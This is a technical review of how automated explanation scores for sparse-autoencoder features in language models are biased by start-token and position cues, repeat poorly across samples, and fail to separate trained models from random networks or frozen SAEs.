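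Computing activations for new windows has its own pitfall. Language models usually receive a special token that marks the start of a text. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows that the share of GPT-2's attention going to this token rises after the early layers and stays high throughout the later ones. Tokens that attract attention like this tend to have a few extremely large internal values. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the two are connected because normalising these values turns them into a nearly constant pattern that other tokens can easily attend to.

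When Chen left out the start token, the first ordinary token took over its role. Its internal state was 29 times as large as the median for the other tokens, and it typically received 84% of the SAE's total activation. The median correlation between the activations on the stored windows and those Neuronpedia had published was then only 0.082. Adding the start token raised this to 0.978, and simply ignoring the first position raised it to 0.985. Nearly all the other values were fine, but one outlier per window dominated the correlation, much as the ten hamster tokens dominated the pet feature's. With such data, "the first word of the text" might well look like a good explanation for many features.

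For fuzzing, the remedy is to give inactive texts the same patterns of marks as activating texts. The highest balanced accuracy possible from marks alone is ½(1 + *D*), where *D* is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences in each pattern's frequency between the two groups. If 80% of activating texts and 10% of inactive texts have one mark, and the rest have two, *D* is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, and the best rule that uses only the marks scores 0.85. If every pattern is equally common in both groups, *D* is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5.

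When Chen copied the marks of activating texts onto inactive texts of the same length, the counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the middle-token rule's from 0.979 to 0.494.

### Score levels and rankings

The language models' scores hardly depended on these cues. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, on the matched marks, its score fell by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B, another open model, improved by 0.028 because it got better at rejecting inactive texts, though a quarter of its replies were unreadable. A model that judges five texts at a time and never sees the right answers probably can't learn that fewer marks mean "yes".

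The one sign that a model might use the position cue was that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Such texts may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate for the same texts fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

Cues are a greater danger if someone trains a simulator on the stored data. Chen trained a small language model on the windows and explanations of 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. On the windows with random peaks, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

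Jev also scored lower on those windows than on the stored ones (0.331 compared with 0.478). Losing the centred peaks may not explain the whole drop, because the new windows were also longer and included a larger share of random text. To separate the causes, Chen cut the same passages in four ways for 43 features and scored each version with Jev.

| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
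| Middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Window length changed the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it very slightly. One likely reason for the length effect is that longer windows offer more chances for false positives. Suppose each of 20 activating windows has one active token, and there are five inactive windows. A simulator that finds every active token but also marks 1% of the others would get a correlation of 0.91 with 17-token windows and 0.74 with 64-token windows. Paulo and colleagues found that example length made little difference to detection and fuzzing scores, which depend on one judgement per text instead of one per token.

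For researchers who want to pick out the best-explained features, the order of the scores matters more than their level. Chen found that Jev's ranking of 49 features on the stored windows had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the ranking by the middle-token rule, and 0.73 with Jev's own ranking on the windows with random peaks. By a criterion set in advance, the position cue would have counted as harmful if the first correlation had been clearly higher than the second. It was lower, so the result does not show that the cue changed the ranking.

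However, this is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. On artificial rankings, the test first detected harm when the position cue made up 60% of the score. Chen also planted a cue in real windows by repeating the middle token. This raised Jev's scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so there was almost nothing for the test to detect. Nobody yet knows how large a change in a real ranking the test would miss.

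Comparisons between dictionaries are also unsettled. Across five dictionaries, the counting rule's score ranged from 0.925 to 0.969, a wider spread than many published differences in fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues reported a median score of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The counting rule scores the smaller dictionary higher, so it can't explain the larger one's lead. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring, matching the marks changed the gap between the two by only 0.004. But the smaller dictionary was slightly ahead with either set of marks, by a margin that could be due to chance, so the published order remains unconfirmed.

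## Repeated scoring and random networks

To compare dictionaries, researchers usually score a few hundred features from each and average the results. This works only if the averages would be similar when the scoring is repeated, and if a dictionary that captures more of what the model has learned gets a higher average. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual features often fail to repeat, and studies of random networks cast doubt on the second condition.

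### Scoring the same features again

The team used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They graded explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the general text collection that also supplied the SAEs' training data), web text from C4, Wikipedia, or computer code.
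- **Draw:** five random samples of ten texts, each taken from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation and three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and each condition covered between 100 and 267 features.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

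ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)].

For random draws, the usual estimate of the ICC is (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*), where *m* is the number of draws, *W* is the average variance of one feature's scores, and *B* is *m* times the variance of the features' mean scores. If the scores are pure noise, *B* and *W* are about equal, so the estimate is close to zero and can be negative. An ICC below 0.5 is usually considered poor, and one of at least 0.75 good. Each cell in the table gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

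| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely change when an explanation is reworded, provided the test texts stay the same. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made this test easy. But when GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

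A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may behave differently in code and in prose. One Pythia feature was explained as bacteria and infection on the Pile and as computer viruses on code. Both explanations scored well in simulation (0.87 and 0.79), and both may be right. But van der Ben and colleagues found that rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

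Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even to the wording. Its average score was only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, which left little difference between features for the ICC to measure. Paulo and colleagues had reported a median of 0.76 for their own fuzzing test, so the low reliability may not apply to other versions.

### Why a new draw changes the score

A new draw can change both the explanation and the score, but the explanations stayed similar. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations and variable assignments. Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while their detection scores were all 0.65. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring.

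Pearson correlation's sensitivity to a few strong activations is a plausible cause, though the study did not test it. Suppose nine of the ten texts have an activation of 10 and the last has 20, and a simulator predicts 9 for one text and 8 for the rest. If it gives the 9 to the strongest text, the correlation is 1; otherwise it is −0.11. The score then depends on a single guess, and the next draw may not contain the strongest text.

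Strong activations can't fully explain the unreliability, because purity was just as unreliable across draws. Purity uses only the order of the activations, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter. Simulation and purity both depend on which texts activate the feature more strongly than others, whereas detection and fuzzing depend only on whether it is active. When every text comes from the top 100, the differences in strength may be small and hard to predict.

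The samples are also very small. The study describes simulation as token-level, but its printed prompt has the simulator give one number per text. If each score therefore compares only ten predictions with ten activations, unrelated lists would give correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. Within each draw, the observed scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35 across features, so chance could account for much of the spread.

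Something else shifted the scores of all features together. The table gives the averages for each draw.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
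| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

With more than 150 features per model, independent random draws should move the average simulation score by only about 0.02. But the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 for Pythia, and the draws that scored high or low for Pythia did the same for Apertus. Each draw may have taken the same positions from every feature's list of 100, for example because the software reset its random-number generator for each feature. If the simulator tends to give higher numbers to texts earlier in its prompt, the order of the sample could then raise or lower every score at once.

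Such a shift increases *W* but not *B*, which helps explain why some ICCs are negative. Removing the shift would not make the scores reliable. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives an ICC for simulation of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

### Steady averages and changing top tens

Detection's mean score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but its ICC was only 0.18, so the ranking of features changed from draw to draw. The test used yes/no answers on ten activating and ten inactive texts, so each answer changes a feature's score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores across features. A single different answer can therefore move a feature a long way up or down the ranking, but these changes mostly cancel out in the mean over 239 features.

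To measure the effect on the best features, van der Ben and colleagues computed the IoU, or Jaccard index, of the top *k* features from two runs. They divided this by *k*/(2*N* − *k*), which is roughly the IoU of two random lists of *k* features drawn from *N*. The result, called lift, is 1 if the two lists agree no better than chance.

The ten Pythia features with the highest simulation scores had a lift of 0.82 across draws. With 239 features, two top-ten lists shared about 0.3 features on average, compared with 0.4 for random lists. Detection had a lift of 2.1, or about 0.9 shared features. When only the wording changed, detection's lift was 42.9, or nine shared features out of ten. Anyone who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study may therefore get an almost entirely different list from each draw.

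Averaging more draws would make scores more reliable if the draws' errors are independent. The average of *m* scores has a reliability of *m*ρ / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where ρ is the ICC of a single score, so averaging doesn't help if the ICC is zero. Detection would need 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The paper recommends repeating a test with several draws before interpreting its scores, and treating an ICC below 0.5 or a lift near 1 as a warning. Scores can pass this check and still be invalid. As Chen notes, a cue present in every setting adds no variance, so the check cannot detect it.

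The study also compared three kinds of SAE: standard ReLU, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. For simulation on Pythia, an appendix attributes 50% of the variance to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the kind of SAE. The main text instead gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for the kind of SAE. In the appendix, the kind of SAE explains at most 3% for every metric and model except detection on Apertus, where it explains 15%.

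The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three kinds of SAE and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. The kind of SAE therefore affected the average about as much as the corpus did, although it accounted for a far smaller share of the variance. This is probably because changing the corpus raises the scores of some features and lowers the scores of others, and these changes mostly cancel in the average. So the shares of variance do not directly show how wrong a comparison of averages would be.

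The averages varied with the draw. The third and fifth draws from the same Pythia SAE differed by 2.7 standard deviations, while the largest difference between two kinds of SAE was 0.44. Using the same sampling procedure for both dictionaries should remove much of this shift, but it can still affect comparisons between papers that used different procedures. The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE averaged lower than the standard one in simulation (0.60 versus 0.76) but slightly higher in detection (0.68 versus 0.66).

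### Single-token features in a randomised network

A perfectly repeatable score may still fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, features from a randomised copy of the model had a higher median automated score than features from the trained model.

The randomised network's features fell into two groups. Some were single-token features, which the researchers defined as features with the same most active token in all 20 of their strongest examples. These were more common than in the trained model, and they often responded to that same token even at their weakest activations. They are very easy to explain and simulate. The other features responded to unrelated things and scored about as low as the model's neurons. When single-token features were excluded, the trained model's features scored higher than the randomised network's.

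A median can hide a split between high-scoring and low-scoring features. Suppose 60% of the random network's features score 0.8 and the rest score 0.1, while 30% of the trained network's features score 0.8 and the rest score 0.5. The random network has the higher median (0.8 compared with 0.5) but the lower mean (0.52 compared with 0.59).

Human ratings favoured the trained model, partly because the rubric also covered a feature's effect on the output. The trained model also scored higher when Claude judged which next tokens fit an explanation. The random features did no better than guessing on that test, which was almost inevitable because their output weights were random. Bricken and colleagues took the single-token features as a sign that SAEs may learn the features of the dataset rather than the network's own representations.

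### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the internal states of five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model,
- the model as it was before any training,
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance,
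- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output,
- a control that used the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and judged the explanations by fuzzing and detection, with AUROC as the score. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed with model size.

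The control suggests that the scores may depend on structure in the input that random weights can preserve. In the random networks, a given word still enters as the same vector each time. If the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of concepts or words and the columns of *D* are their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the sparse list stays the same, and an SAE can still search for it. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network can make its inputs sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in language models.

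One example is a feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model that is active on the word "papers". The explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct and deserves a high score, because it predicts the activations. But the score cannot be evidence that the network learned anything about papers, because the network was never trained.

To look for more complex features, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If *pₜ* is token *t*'s share of the total activation in the strongest examples, the entropy is

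*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*.

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero. If half of the pet feature's activation falls on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hamster", its entropy is 1.36 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the control's features also had high entropy and their explanations failed. High entropy together with a high score is more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, features active on a wider range of tokens had lower fuzzing scores, but some of the trained model's features were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations. An average over all features hides this difference.

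Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they mention earlier work on chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They suggest that language differs from chess because words are already sparse and meaningful before any network processes them. They also cite the one-layer study as a case where automated scores separated trained from random networks, although that study's appendix reports a higher median score for the random network.

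The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. For Pythia-1B, the team trained very small SAEs, with only twice as many features as the internal state has dimensions and only four features active at a time. These reconstructed the state clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their explanation scores were similar.

### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

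- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving others unchanged.

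| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the explanation test, GPT-4o mini described 200 features per SAE, then judged 50 activating and 50 random inactive texts for each feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both) for the soft-frozen one, each from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics cannot be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

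The explanation result is less surprising than it sounds, because the test covers only when a feature is active. The soft-frozen SAE had a fully trainable encoder, so it could learn when to activate each feature. The frozen encoder is the baseline with random activation patterns. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect the difference. Even so, 0.7 is about four standard deviations above guessing on 100 texts, so many random patterns had an explanation that worked to some extent.

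"Soft-frozen" directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value *d*₀ can be written as 0.8*d*₀ + 0.6*u*, where *u* is any direction at right angles to *d*₀. Training can choose *u* freely, so the result can have a cosine of about 0.6 with something the model has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The chance that any random starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given learned one is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, according to the paper. This rules out a close match between a soft-frozen direction and a learned one, but not a partial match.

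A stricter minimum cosine of 0.95 gives better evidence because it shrinks the freely chosen part from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and probing to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. The paper does not report explanation scores at this limit.

The headline comparison also uses the frozen decoder as the baseline for probing but the soft-frozen one for explanations and editing. Across all the models, layers and baselines, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though the differences were often small.

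A separate experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions in the data occurred independently of each other, which is unlikely in a real language model.

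Korznikov and colleagues also tested the objection that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. When classifiers used five features instead of one, the fully trained SAEs led the best frozen ones by only 3 to 8%. They add that a defence based on groups would not help researchers who label or change one feature at a time. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and recommend comparing new designs with at least the frozen versions.
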